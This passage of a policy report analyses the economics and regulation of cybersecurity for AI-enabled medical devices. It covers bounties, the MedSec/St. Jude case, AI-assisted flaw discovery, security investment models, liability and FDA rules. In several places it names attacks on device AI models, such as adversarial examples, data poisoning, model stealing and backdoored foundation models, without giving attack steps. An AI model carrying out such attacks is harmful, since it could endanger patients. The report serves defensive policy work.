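A company can make its bounty terms clearer by stating which AI flaws qualify. Google's 2023 bounty criteria for AI products covered adversarial examples that reliably fool a security control, and attacks that extract the exact design or parameters of a confidential model. They excluded wrong answers that give an attacker no convincing way to do harm. A device maker could similarly pay for any altered input that reliably changes a dose or hides a disease, as long as the finder describes a realistic way to deliver it to the device.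 It could also let researchers test for data poisoning on a separate copy of the training system that contains invented patient records.

### MedSec, Muddy Waters and St. Jude Medical

In 2016, the security company MedSec found flaws in pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. It took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, instead of reporting them to the manufacturer. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits if it can buy them back at a lower price. MedSec's fees depended partly on how much Muddy Waters earned from shorting St. Jude's shares.

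Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016, while the healthcare company Abbott was buying St. Jude for $25 billion. It claimed that an attacker could make the implant malfunction or drain its battery through Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that reads the implant by radio and sends the data to the patient's doctor. Muddy Waters left out the technical details an attacker would need. It predicted that St. Jude could lose nearly half its revenue for about two years.

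St. Jude's shares fell that day from about $82 to $78. Someone who had sold 100,000 borrowed shares just before the report could have made about $400,000 by the close, before costs.

St. Jude called the claims false and misleading and sued both firms for defamation in September. Researchers at the University of Michigan also questioned part of the evidence. They produced the same error messages with a working defibrillator that was not connected to a heart, so the messages did not prove that an attack had disabled the device. But they did not conclude that the devices were secure. In October, the security firm Bishop Fox, which Muddy Waters' side had hired for the lawsuit, said it had reproduced attacks on the implants.

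In January 2017, the FDA confirmed the main danger, which was that an intruder could alter the transmitter and use it to send the implant commands that might drain the battery or cause wrong pacing or shocks. The FDA knew of no patients harmed this way and advised people to keep using the transmitter. Abbott, which by then owned St. Jude, began sending a software fix to the transmitters automatically on the day of the FDA's notice, 137 days after the report.

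In April 2017, an FDA warning letter to Abbott revealed that an outside assessment commissioned by the manufacturer had identified security risks in April 2014. The company had not properly included those findings in its own risk ratings. It had been warned more than two years before MedSec's findings became public.

The implants took longer to fix. In August 2017, the FDA approved new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, which clinics had to install in person. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated a 0.003 percent chance that a pacemaker would stop working completely and a 0.023 percent chance that it would lose its settings. At those rates, updating all of them would cause about 14 to fail and 107 to lose their settings. For patients who depend on a pacemaker for every heartbeat, the update was not clearly safer than the flaw. The update for the defibrillators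 followed in April 2018, about 20 months after the report.

### Should finders profit from disclosure?

The 2014 assessment is the best argument for what MedSec did. The manufacturer had failed to act properly on its own consultants' findings, so it might well have ignored an outsider's too, as MedSec said it feared. Short selling can also pay for research that no bounty would cover. It moves some of the burden of poor security from patients to shareholders, who can replace the managers. A short seller also has some reason to be accurate, because it can lose money or a defamation case if its claims prove false.

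The short seller profits when the share price falls, whether or not anyone fixes the device. Muddy Waters could have collected its gain within a day, while some patients waited 20 months for a repair. The arrangement also rewards alarming claims and works best if the manufacturer has no warning. It offers nothing to someone who finds a flaw in a private company's product, because there are no public shares to sell.

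A bounty ties payment more closely to the repair. A manufacturer could pay part of it when it confirms the flaw and the rest when a fix is available, with a deadline after which the finder may publish. This wouldn't work if the company refused to accept the report, so the finder also needs somewhere else to report the flaw, such as the FDA. Selling shares short before telling the manufacturer or the FDA seems hard to justify when patients can't easily stop using the device. It could also weaken a finder's legal position today, because a prosecutor or court might doubt that the research was mainly meant to improve safety.

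### How AI changes the incentives

As AI lowers the cost of searching for flaws, the price of the device becomes a larger share of the total. Suppose a researcher buys a device programmer for $3,000 and spends 300 hours studying it at $60 an hour. The project costs $21,000, and the purchase accounts for 14 percent. If AI cuts the work to 30 hours and costs $500 to run, the total falls to $5,300, and the purchase accounts for 57 percent. On these invented numbers, lending researchers a device would encourage them far more than it did before.

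When AI searches for software flaws, most of the remaining labour is checking the results, as in Forescout's search of networking software. *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Forescout's AI system also found 40 percent of the flaws already known in that software. An attacker with similar tools could find many of the same flaws, so keeping a report private for months protects patients less than it used to. But the system missed the other 60 percent, so a manufacturer can't treat a search that finds no flaws as proof of safety.

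Device makers seldom publish their source code, which adds a little to the cost of finding flaws. Forescout's searches of compiled software cost about six times as much as its searches of source code and took twice as long. At these prices, keeping source code secret would deter few attackers.

Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats, expected attackers to benefit soon from AI that can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. Its May 2026 bulletin, *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications*, written with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, assessed an Anthropic model with this ability. The bulletin predicted that such tools would spread worldwide by late 2026 and that Chinese firms would match the model within 6 to 12 months. According to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*, the bulletin's main comparison was with Cobalt Strike, a program for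 testing defences that criminals had misused against hospitals for years.

The September 2026 attack through the image-labelling program MONAI Label fits this forecast, since AI agents found and used an unknown flaw in medical software. But the bulletin is about the health sector in general, and its evidence comes from the model's record against ordinary software and simulated company networks, not from a medical device.

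*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published each month doubled in 2026, and that half of those discovered by AI could let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. This increase weakens the case for paying per report. The widely used data-transfer program curl stopped offering bounties in January 2026, after the people who maintain its code had spent too much time on poor AI-written reports. Since October, they have asked people to post reports of low and medium severity publicly (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). A device maker that introduces a bounty now would probably do better to pay only for flaws that the finder has reproduced on the actual product.

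### Whether repair is now scarcer than discovery

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its models to find and fix flaws, offers the best public figures on this question. The part that outsiders can measure concerns open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
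| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 12 percent of the reported flaws had a patch. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a harsher analysis by the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 fixes. Both figures come from Anthropic's data. VulnCheck counted only findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 12 percent figure includes every patch that maintainers have released, even if they never replied to the report. The 12 percent figure is the better measure of how many flaws were repaired. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models.

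Even the 12 percent figure probably understates how quickly maintainers repair flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the ledger grew from 2,736 to 7,349 entries between 8 September and 2 November, so many maintainers may have had only a few weeks to respond. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those may not describe real flaws.

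The quality of unchecked reports varies widely. According to Poireault, curl's lead developer examined 34 and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. The maintainer of the code-analysis program radare2 received 372 at once, tested them all and found no false alarms. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) calls this a challenge for a hobby project with one maintainer. Both projects were short of time, curl for checking reports and radare2 for fixing the code.

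AI has so far helped less with repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complex, serious flaws. The models rarely closed every route for an attack without changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws are presumably easier to fix. Still, an unnoticed change in behaviour is especially dangerous in software that calculates a dose.

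After the original code is patched, the fix must still reach the medical devices that use it, as with the SweynTooth flaws. One flaw on Anthropic's list, in wolfSSL, an encryption library for small connected devices, let attackers forge the certificates that prove a server's identity. The library's developers have fixed it, but an insulin pump with an old copy might still accept a forged certificate.

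A manufacturer may not know that it needs the patch. In an earlier study, Forescout found that some suppliers had fixed flaws without announcing them, which left millions of devices vulnerable without their makers' knowledge. A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, would help a manufacturer connect an announced flaw to its devices, but it can't reveal a flaw that the supplier hasn't announced.

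Hospitals add another delay, taking an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, according to *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026). The figure comes from an announcement about a project to speed up these updates, so the company involved has some interest in the figure being high. It also covers hospital equipment in general, not just AI-enabled devices.

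There is much less direct evidence on AI-assisted discovery in medical devices. Forescout reported 54 of the 66 new flaws in its study to suppliers and maintainers. By mid-November, Siemens had identified affected products, all building controllers, while other vendors were still investigating (Pogorelec names no affected medical device). JVN's *CISA ICS Advisory / ICS Medical Advisory（2026年12月01日）* (2026) lists warnings that US authorities published in December about the medical imaging toolkit DCMTK and about Mirth Connect, which moves data between hospital systems. It does not indicate whether AI found either flaw. Nobody seems to have counted the flaws AI has found in AI-enabled medical devices or measured how long manufacturers took to fix them.

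Repair seems scarcer than discovery for the open-source components inside these devices, because anyone can search the code but a fix has to pass through several companies. For the manufacturer's own code and model, a shortage of access probably still limits discovery. Anthropic searches closed software only with authorisation, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, and an independent researcher needs either permission or a device to take apart. Cheaper AI will not remove this limit unless manufacturers give more people access.

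## What manufacturers gain and lose by investing in security

Outside researchers can report a flaw, but the manufacturer decides whether to repair it and how much to spend on preventing the next one. A profit-maximising company compares this spending with its own losses from an attack. Other people's losses affect its decision only if they also cost the company money, for example through lawsuits or lost sales.

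### Who pays and who bears the loss

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose decision caused it. Suppose the maker of an insulin-dosing app saves money by accepting glucose readings without checking which meter sent them, and an attacker exploits this. The table divides an invented loss of $40 million among the people affected.

| Who bears the loss | Main costs | Amount |
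|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Investigation, repairs, lost sales | $10 million |
| Patients | Injuries, lost earnings | $15 million |
| Hospitals | Disrupted care, extra staff time | $10 million |
| Insurers | Treatment of the injured | $5 million |

A company that counts only its own $10 million will spend less on security than everyone else would want. But more security isn't always better, because it can raise the price of a useful device or delay it, and adversarial training can cause a model to miss disease.

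Companies can also spend too much on security. If criminals attack whichever company has the weakest defences, one manufacturer's improvements send them to a competitor, and each may spend heavily just to stay ahead of the others. This seems plausible for ransomware gangs, which can choose among many victims, but less so for a poisoned public dataset, which affects every company that trains on it.

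### What buyers cannot see

Manufacturers would have more reason to invest in security if hospitals paid more for secure devices. But while a hospital can compare two mammography products on price and published accuracy, it usually has no comparable figure for how well they resist attack. Mitra's team found that manufacturers' public summaries are often little help.

Suppose a secure version of a device costs $5,000 more to make, and a hospital would pay $8,000 more for it if the hospital could be sure it was secure. Every manufacturer says its product is secure, and the hospital believes about half of them are right. The hospital will therefore pay only $4,000 more for a device that is claimed to be secure, which is less than the extra cost of making one. No manufacturer makes the secure version, even though both sides would have gained from the sale. The economist George Akerlof described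 this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars.

The seller of an AI-enabled device, like the buyer, may not know how secure the device is. Levy's team showed that a defence can do well in its designers' own tests and still fail against an adaptive attack. A manufacturer could therefore sell a weak defence at a high price without intending to mislead anyone.

*Healthcare faces growing AI medical device security risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of more than 550 healthcare decision-makers in the United States, Britain and Germany. Healthcare organisations had begun to consider AI risks when buying devices but had few standard ways to compare products or decide how much risk to accept. Some admitted they were already using AI-enabled devices whose risks they did not fully understand or control. It was often unclear whether IT security, biomedical engineering or the purchasing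 department should review these risks.

RunSafe, a security vendor that sells runtime protection, commissioned the survey, so the conclusion that such protection is becoming more common deserves some caution. The finding that buyers lack a common standard is easier to believe because it matches what Mitra's team found in the public summaries.

A manufacturer can make its security claims more believable by paying for an independent adaptive attack and publishing the result, or by promising to compensate the hospital if an attack succeeds. The promise would cost a manufacturer of insecure devices more than a manufacturer of secure ones, so it gives the buyer better evidence than an advertisement does. The promise is good evidence only if the company has enough money or insurance to pay.

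### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect information, given what it could lose. In one simple version of their model, the company chooses the amount *z* that makes this total as small as possible:

*vL*/(*az* + 1) + *z*

- *v* is the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing extra.
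- *L* is the loss from a breach.
- *a* measures how effective each dollar of spending is.
- *z* is the spending in dollars.

The first part is the expected loss remaining after the spending, and the second is the spending. More spending always lowers the chance of a breach, but each dollar lowers it less than the one before. If *a* is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, while the next $100,000 lowers it only from a half to a third of the original level.

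The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar:

*avL*/(*az* + 1)² = 1

Solving this for *z* gives:

*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*

The table applies the formula to the invented loss above, with *v* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.00001. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real manufacturer.

| | Counting only the manufacturer's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
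|---|---|---|
| Loss from a breach | $10 million | $40 million |
| Best spending | $216,000 | $532,000 |
| Remaining chance of a breach | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's remaining expected loss | $1.26 million | $0.63 million |

Moving from the first column to the second costs the manufacturer another $316,000 and reduces everyone's combined expected loss by about $632,000. The manufacturer's own share of that reduction is only $158,000, so it would lose money by doing what is best overall.

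Under the formula, a company spends nothing on security if its own loss would be $1 million or less. A start-up can't lose much more than it owns, so a company worth $2 million would spend about $41,000 even if its device could cause $40 million of harm. Small companies may therefore have the weakest incentives, although some make devices as dangerous as those of large companies.

Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broad classes of formula, a company should never spend more than 37 percent of its expected loss. For the formula used here, the limit is 25 percent. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that mathematicians later extended the 37 percent rule to many other formulas. But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case in which a company should spend up to 50 percent, so the rule isn't universal. A manufacturer that applied the rule to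 its own expected loss would also leave out the losses of patients and hospitals.

The model also matters for old equipment. Under some assumptions, a company should spend the most on moderately vulnerable systems and little on extremely vulnerable ones, which cost too much to protect. This makes sense for a company's own customer list, but if a device can injure people, a flaw that is too expensive to repair may be a reason to withdraw the product, an option the model leaves out.

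### Where the model fails for attacks on AI

The example assumes that an attempted attack is certain. Gordon and Loeb's full model multiplies the loss by the probability of an attempt, which nobody knows for attacks on a medical device's AI model. If the probability is one in ten, the best amount for the manufacturer to spend falls from $216,000 to nothing, while the best amount given everyone's losses is still $100,000. A manufacturer that doubts anyone will attack its AI model can therefore justify spending nothing, even if it accepts every other number in the example.

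Gordon and Loeb also assume that the probability of an attempted attack is fixed, whatever the company does. AI tools that make flaws easier to find are likely to raise that probability over the life of a device. The model covers a single period, so it can't represent an attacker who buys a product and studies it for several years, or a manufacturer that must respond each time someone breaks a defence.

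The assumption that every extra dollar helps a little is especially doubtful for defences inside the AI model. A manufacturer might spend $200,000 on a detector and get almost no protection from an attacker who knows how it works. More spending also cannot always bring the chance of a successful attack close to zero, contrary to the assumption in the economic model, because a glucose meter under radio interference can correctly sign a false reading. Some defences also cause harms that *z* does not include, such as cancers missed by a more robust but less accurate AI model.

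Modeling several threats would probably add insight for AI-enabled devices, although Gordon and Loeb consider only one for simplicity and doubt that a more complex model would add much. Encrypting the link from a glucose meter, for example, makes it harder to inject false data but does nothing about poisoned training data. The manufacturer needs separate estimates for each attack to decide how to divide its budget.

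The model also assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million the same as a certain loss of $100,000. Gordon and Loeb do not apply the model to catastrophic losses, for which this assumption is unrealistic. A poisoned AI model that misses cancers in hundreds of hospitals at once could be such a loss. The example still shows why private and social spending differ, but a manufacturer shouldn't use it to set a security budget.

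### What the attacks of 2026 cost device makers

Seven medical technology companies disclosed cyberattacks in the first half of 2026, and none involved a compromised device, according to DHI's *Medtech breaches keep hitting corporate IT, not devices* (2026). The attackers went after targets such as internal applications, billing systems and customer portals. Many wanted to steal data and demand money, though others seemed mainly to want to disrupt the company.

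Stryker, which makes surgical equipment and implants, was one of the first victims. On 11 March, attackers disrupted its Microsoft systems worldwide. They wiped data from thousands of company computers and other devices and briefly disabled its electronic ordering, Cybersecurity Dive reported. First-quarter sales, excluding effects such as acquisitions, were about $317 million below analysts' expectations, according to an RBC analyst cited by Healthcare Dive. Adjusted earnings per share fell 8.5 percent from a year earlier to $2.60, which Stryker's finance chief attributed to weak sales growth and idle factories, according to Medical Device Network.

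In August, a cyberattack on Boston Scientific, whose products include heart implants, stopped the company from processing and shipping orders and disrupted manufacturing. Two weeks later, the company said it was unlikely to meet its financial forecasts, and its shares fell more than 4 percent that morning, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Insider Monkey's *Could Boston Scientific's $300 Million Cyber Hit Be Mostly a 2026 Problem?* cites a Wells Fargo estimate that the attack could cost the company about $300 million in third-quarter sales.

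Boston Scientific (2026) later reported third-quarter sales of $5.138 billion, up 1.5 percent from a year earlier. With another $300 million, growth would have been about 7.4 percent. In July, the company had forecast growth of 5.5 to 6.5 percent for the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Boston Scientific Says Unlikely to Meet 2026 Forecast After Cyberattack Disruption* (2026). The $300 million estimate may therefore be somewhat high, although growth can vary from quarter to quarter. The company had also cut its forecasts twice before the attack, so its weak year had other causes too.

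A manufacturer loses less revenue when customers delay purchases than when they cancel them. J.P. Morgan analysts, cited by MedTech Dive, expected Stryker to recover more of its sales than Boston Scientific because hospitals could still buy Stryker's equipment later. Boston Scientific sells more products that are used up in each procedure, so it loses the sale if doctors go ahead without them. Stryker also had at least nine months left in the year to catch up, while Boston Scientific had four.

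These losses give manufacturers a strong reason to protect their business systems. Suppose an attack like the one on Boston Scientific costs a company $300 million in sales, half of which would have been profit. With the same *v* and *a* as before, the company should spend about $1.1 million to prevent it, five times as much as in the dosing-app example. No manufacturer has publicly reported a comparable loss from an attack that fooled its device's model.

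Some of this spending also protects patients. A company that keeps intruders out of its network also protects its training data and the keys it uses to sign updates. But it gains much less from making a model robust or checking the origin of glucose readings, because the attacks these measures guard against mostly harm patients.

The attacks on business systems also affected patients. Stryker's *A Message To Our Customers* (2026) states that the company's products were safe to use, but that shipping delays had led hospitals to reschedule some operations needing personalised implants. The NHS in Britain set up a temporary ordering system. Boston Scientific's *Update on recent cybersecurity incident* (2026) reports no known effect on the function of the company's heart implants or on patients already using remote monitoring. However, the attack made new implants less useful, because clinics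 could not activate remote monitoring for them. Newly implanted heart monitors still recorded irregular episodes, but doctors could see the recordings only when the patient visited a clinic.

Device flaws still mattered in 2026. Patel and colleagues note that the FDA acted that year on a flaw in Portrait Core, a patient monitoring product, that could have let an intruder disrupt monitoring or alarms. Such flaws can cost manufacturers money even without an attack, as the insulin pump recalls and the fall in St. Jude Medical's share price showed.

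### Legal liability

Courts and governments can make a manufacturer pay for some of the losses that others would otherwise bear. In the dosing-app example, if the company had to compensate patients for their full $15 million, its own loss would rise to $25 million and its best level of security spending would rise from $216,000 to $400,000. If patients recovered only a fifth of their losses, perhaps because most never learned of the attack, its best level of spending would be about $261,000.

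In the United States, the False Claims Act lets the government recover money from companies that submit false claims for federal funds. A private person can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. In July 2025, Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle such a case, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

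The government alleged that Illumina had sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software between February 2016 and September 2023. It also alleged that Illumina had failed to build security into the design, give its product security team enough resources or properly correct risky features, and had falsely claimed that the software met international and US security standards. The settlement included no finding of liability. SC Media reported that Illumina denied the allegations and said it had settled to avoid further cost and uncertainty.

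Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who brought the case, received $1.9 million, or about 19 percent of the settlement. Employees often know about weaknesses that buyers can't see, and a reward like this gives them a reason to disclose them. The allegations concerned how Illumina had designed and described its products, and the government did not need to show that an attacker had harmed anyone. Such harm could be hard to prove for AI-enabled devices, because an attack on a model could easily look like an ordinary error.

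The law protects government money, however, so a company that sells only to private buyers with no federal funding may have little to fear from it. The Illumina case also did not involve attacks on machine learning, and a manufacturer that made no claims about adversarial examples would be harder to accuse of misrepresenting its protection against them. Inside Privacy describes the settlement as the latest in a series on cybersecurity, so other federal suppliers have reason to check their own claims.

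Attacks on business systems can lead to legal costs too. Ratican, Razmazma and Sussmann warn in *Lessons for Medical Technology Companies After Cyber Incident at Medical Device Manufacturer* that regulators and investors may examine a company closely even if the attackers never touched its devices, and that class actions may follow.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider its cybersecurity. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state applies it through national law.

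Under other provisions, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient even if a hacker exploited a defect in the product. It can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that was under its control. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. This presumption could help someone harmed by a neural network whose errors even its developers can't explain, although the company can try to rebut it.

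These rules do not help a patient who never suspects an attack. They also exclude a hospital's own business losses and products already on the market, which remain under the previous rules. Since the new rules have not taken effect, nobody knows how much they will change manufacturers' spending. They seem more likely to encourage secure updates and better records than research on rare attacks, because a court can judge a missing patch more easily than a model's robustness.

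### What hospitals can require in contracts

A hospital can recover some of its own losses through its purchase contract. The contract could require a software bill of materials, ten years of security updates and prompt notice of serious flaws. It could also make the manufacturer pay for disruption caused by a flaw it failed to repair. In the dosing-app example, making the company pay for the hospitals' $10 million in losses as well as the patients' $15 million would raise the security spending that is best for the company to about $492,000, close to the $532,000 that is best overall.

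For an AI-enabled device, the hospital could also ask which base model the manufacturer used, where the training data came from and how the product performed in an adaptive attack by outside testers. It could require notice before any change to the model. These terms would give the hospital information that public summaries rarely include, but it would still need someone who can judge the answers.

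Hospitals can base such terms on a published template. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, through which US health organisations and government agencies cooperate on threats, has published model contract language for medical device cybersecurity. The first version appeared in 2022 and the second in 2025, according to its Cybersecurity Working Group's *2025 Annual Report*. A shared template saves legal fees and lets manufacturers prepare for similar demands from many customers.

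The model contract doesn't seem to have attracted much attention. According to the report, it had 1,121 views and downloads in 2025, out of about 440,000 for all the group's publications. This is only a rough guide to adoption, since one reader may have passed the contract to many hospitals or read it without using it. That year, another of the council's task groups was working on what hospitals and manufacturers should expect from each other, including on cost, when devices need patches.

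Bargaining power also affects what a contract can achieve. A large hospital chain can refuse a product if the manufacturer won't accept its terms. A small rural hospital may have to sign the manufacturer's standard contract, which may limit damages to the price of the device. If the device costs $50,000 and an attack closes a department for a week, the hospital would bear most of the loss under that limit. Small hospitals could gain more bargaining power by buying together.

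DHI points out that most hospital reviews of suppliers focus on whether the device itself is secure. The 2026 attacks give hospitals reason to also ask how a manufacturer would continue deliveries, updates and remote monitoring if it lost its own network. A contract could require the manufacturer to test a backup for these services once a year.

### Time to market, old products and shared defences

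Security testing can delay a product, and the delay may cost more than the test. Suppose a new device would earn $500,000 a month, and outside testers need two months to attack the finished model. The company gives up $1 million of early profit, nearly five times the $216,000 spent in the earlier example. If hospitals would still buy the device two months later, much of this profit is only postponed. But radiology departments have many products to choose from, and a department that has already connected a competitor's software to its PACS has little reason to switch.

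A manufacturer can reduce the delay from security testing by doing it during development, while clinical studies are under way. It can also release the product first and plan to repair flaws later. This may be reasonable if flaws can be fixed by a signed software update that takes minutes to install, but it is riskier if the flaw is in a sensor or in a model that would need months of retraining.

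A manufacturer must keep paying for an old product's security after most of the sales have ended. Suppose a security team for one product costs $600,000 a year. That is $300 per device when 2,000 are in use, but $3,000 when only 200 remain. Ending support saves this money and may persuade the remaining hospitals to buy a newer device. A machine-learned product costs more to support because the company must also keep the training data, the test images and staff who can retrain an old model.

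Yearly fees give the company a better reason to keep issuing updates, because customers who stop receiving them can stop paying. These fees suit standalone software better than a scanner that a hospital buys once and keeps for 15 years. Lagonsin reports that hospitals are adding AI tools to systems that they can't easily patch. Even a manufacturer that supports its own product well may therefore have to connect it to equipment that nobody supports.

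Some of the most useful defences would benefit a whole industry, which makes each company reluctant to pay for them. Suppose a public set of manipulated scans for testing models costs $1 million to create and would save each of ten manufacturers $300,000. Together they would gain $2 million after costs, but a manufacturer that paid for it alone would lose $700,000, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. They could contribute $100,000 each if they could agree on the design and stop others from using the scans for free, or a public agency could fund the set.

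Digital signatures on scans have a similar problem. A scanner maker gains little from signing its images until PACS and viewer companies check the signatures, and those companies gain little from checking while few scanners sign. A large hospital group could break this deadlock by requiring signatures in its next scanner contract and signature checks in its next PACS contract.

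## Approval rules and the evidence they demand

A regulator can keep an insecure device out of every hospital in the country, while a hospital can only refuse to buy it for itself. In the United States, the European Union and Korea, manufacturers need permission to sell most devices that could seriously harm a patient. If security work is a condition of that permission, even a manufacturer that doubts anyone will attack its devices has a reason to pay for it. How much patients gain depends on what evidence the regulator asks for and whether its staff can evaluate that evidence.

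### How the power to refuse sale changes spending

In the earlier example, the maker of an insulin-dosing app had no financial reason to spend anything on security if the chance of an attempted attack was one in ten. Now suppose the regulator will not authorise the app without $400,000 of security work, and the app would earn $500,000 a month. The first month of sales would cover the cost of the work. The company no longer has to estimate how likely an attack is to justify the spending, because it cannot sell the app without doing the work.

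The FDA can put a submission on hold for up to 180 days while the manufacturer answers its questions. For this app, a 180-day hold would postpone about $3 million of earnings.

Approval rules can also do harm. If the required work cost more than the device could earn, the company would drop the product and patients would lose its benefits. A company that spends money to satisfy a reviewer also has little reason to do anything the reviewer won't check. For example, if the reviewer confirms only that a threat model exists, the company can submit the cheapest one it can produce.

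### What Section 524B requires

Congress added Section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software that the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and have technical features that an attacker could exploit. The FDA interprets connectivity broadly, so a Bluetooth radio or a USB port can be enough. Most AI-enabled devices would qualify, including phone apps like d-Nav.

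A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device must:

- submit a plan to find and address vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a process for coordinated vulnerability disclosure
- design, develop and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- release updates on a justified, regular schedule for known vulnerabilities that pose an unacceptable risk, and as soon as possible for critical ones
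- give the FDA a software bill of materials that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

The FDA gave manufacturers a few months to adjust, but since October 2023 it has been able to refuse to begin reviewing a submission that lacks this information. Failing to meet the requirements for secure processes and updates is also a prohibited act under the law, so the FDA can take a manufacturer to court after the device is on sale.

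A device already on the market in March 2023 does not have to meet these requirements unless its manufacturer changes it enough to need a new submission. Hospitals may use such devices for another decade or more.

The duties are also less clear for equipment that other companies make. The FDA treats the manufacturer's own update servers and the device's connections to hospital networks as related systems. A patient's glucose meter from another company is harder to classify, even though many of the flaws that Mitra and colleagues found across 15 devices were in equipment of this kind.

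A software bill of materials does not have to list the public images used to train a device's model, and it isn't clear whether it must name the foundation model inside the product. A hospital therefore might not be able to use these lists to find which of its devices contain a foundation model with a known backdoor.

### Where the law ends and recommendations begin

The FDA issued the current version of its premarket cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, according to *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026), which compares ten regulatory documents from the United States, the EU and Korea. The guidance describes how manufacturers can meet the legal requirements and what the FDA recommends beyond them.

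| Subject | Required by Section 524B | Recommended in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A plan to find and address them | Named staff, sources to monitor and target times for repair |
| Secure development | Processes that give reasonable assurance of security | A threat model, diagrams of the whole system, and tests that include attempts to break in |
| Updates | Regular updates, with faster ones for critical flaws | Records of how long repairs take to reach devices in use |
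| Components | A software bill of materials | The date when support for each component ends |
| Adversarial examples and data poisoning | Not mentioned | Covered mainly in a separate draft on AI |

A manufacturer may depart from the guidance if it can satisfy the law another way. Jung and Son argue that in practice companies must follow such guidance to get permission to sell. One of them has prepared submissions in all three jurisdictions, so this view deserves some weight, but they compared documents and did not examine the regulators' decisions. A small company facing a costly delay would probably follow a recommendation even if it thought a cheaper method was just as safe.

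It isn't known whether following the guidance prevents attacks. *Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in the EU and US* (Ostermann, Mathias and colleagues, 2025) compared the FDA's guidance at that time and its EU counterpart with a checklist of 73 requirements that the team compiled from established standards. The team then looked at ten serious vulnerabilities in medical devices and found that the FDA's guidance covered the weaknesses behind all ten. The EU's guidance did not explicitly cover three, which came from passwords or other credentials written permanently into the software.

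This test is easy to pass, because a manufacturer can read a recommendation and still make the mistake. Neither document explicitly covered the failure to check that incoming data is valid, which is one of the most common software weaknesses. That omission matters for an insulin app that must accept or reject a reading of 250. The checklist had no category for machine learning, so the study can't show how well the guidance addresses attacks on a model.

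### What the FDA has written about attacks on models

The FDA's most direct treatment of these attacks is a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from 7 January 2025, which supplements the general cybersecurity guidance, according to National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025). It was still a draft in March 2026, when Jung and Son completed their search. The threats it names are:

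- data poisoning
- model evasion, which includes adversarial examples
- model stealing
- model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out details of its training data
- data leakage, or the exposure of private information
- overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to do well on new patients
- bias and performance drift, or a gradual loss of accuracy.

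Overfitting, bias and drift usually have innocent causes. They count as security threats here because an attacker could bring them about deliberately.

HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists the measures that the FDA recommends, which include adversarial training, checks on incoming data, watermarks and continuous monitoring. It also lists computing a digital fingerprint of the training data, which takes almost no computing time and would reveal later tampering, though not poisoned images that were there from the start. Adversarial training takes far more computing time and can make a model miss disease, so a manufacturer that adopted every measure without weighing its effects could end up with a worse device.

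In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices such as a chatbot that advises patients. On its page for the paper, the agency says that the document is not guidance, even in draft, and sets no expectations for future submissions. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, suggests that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

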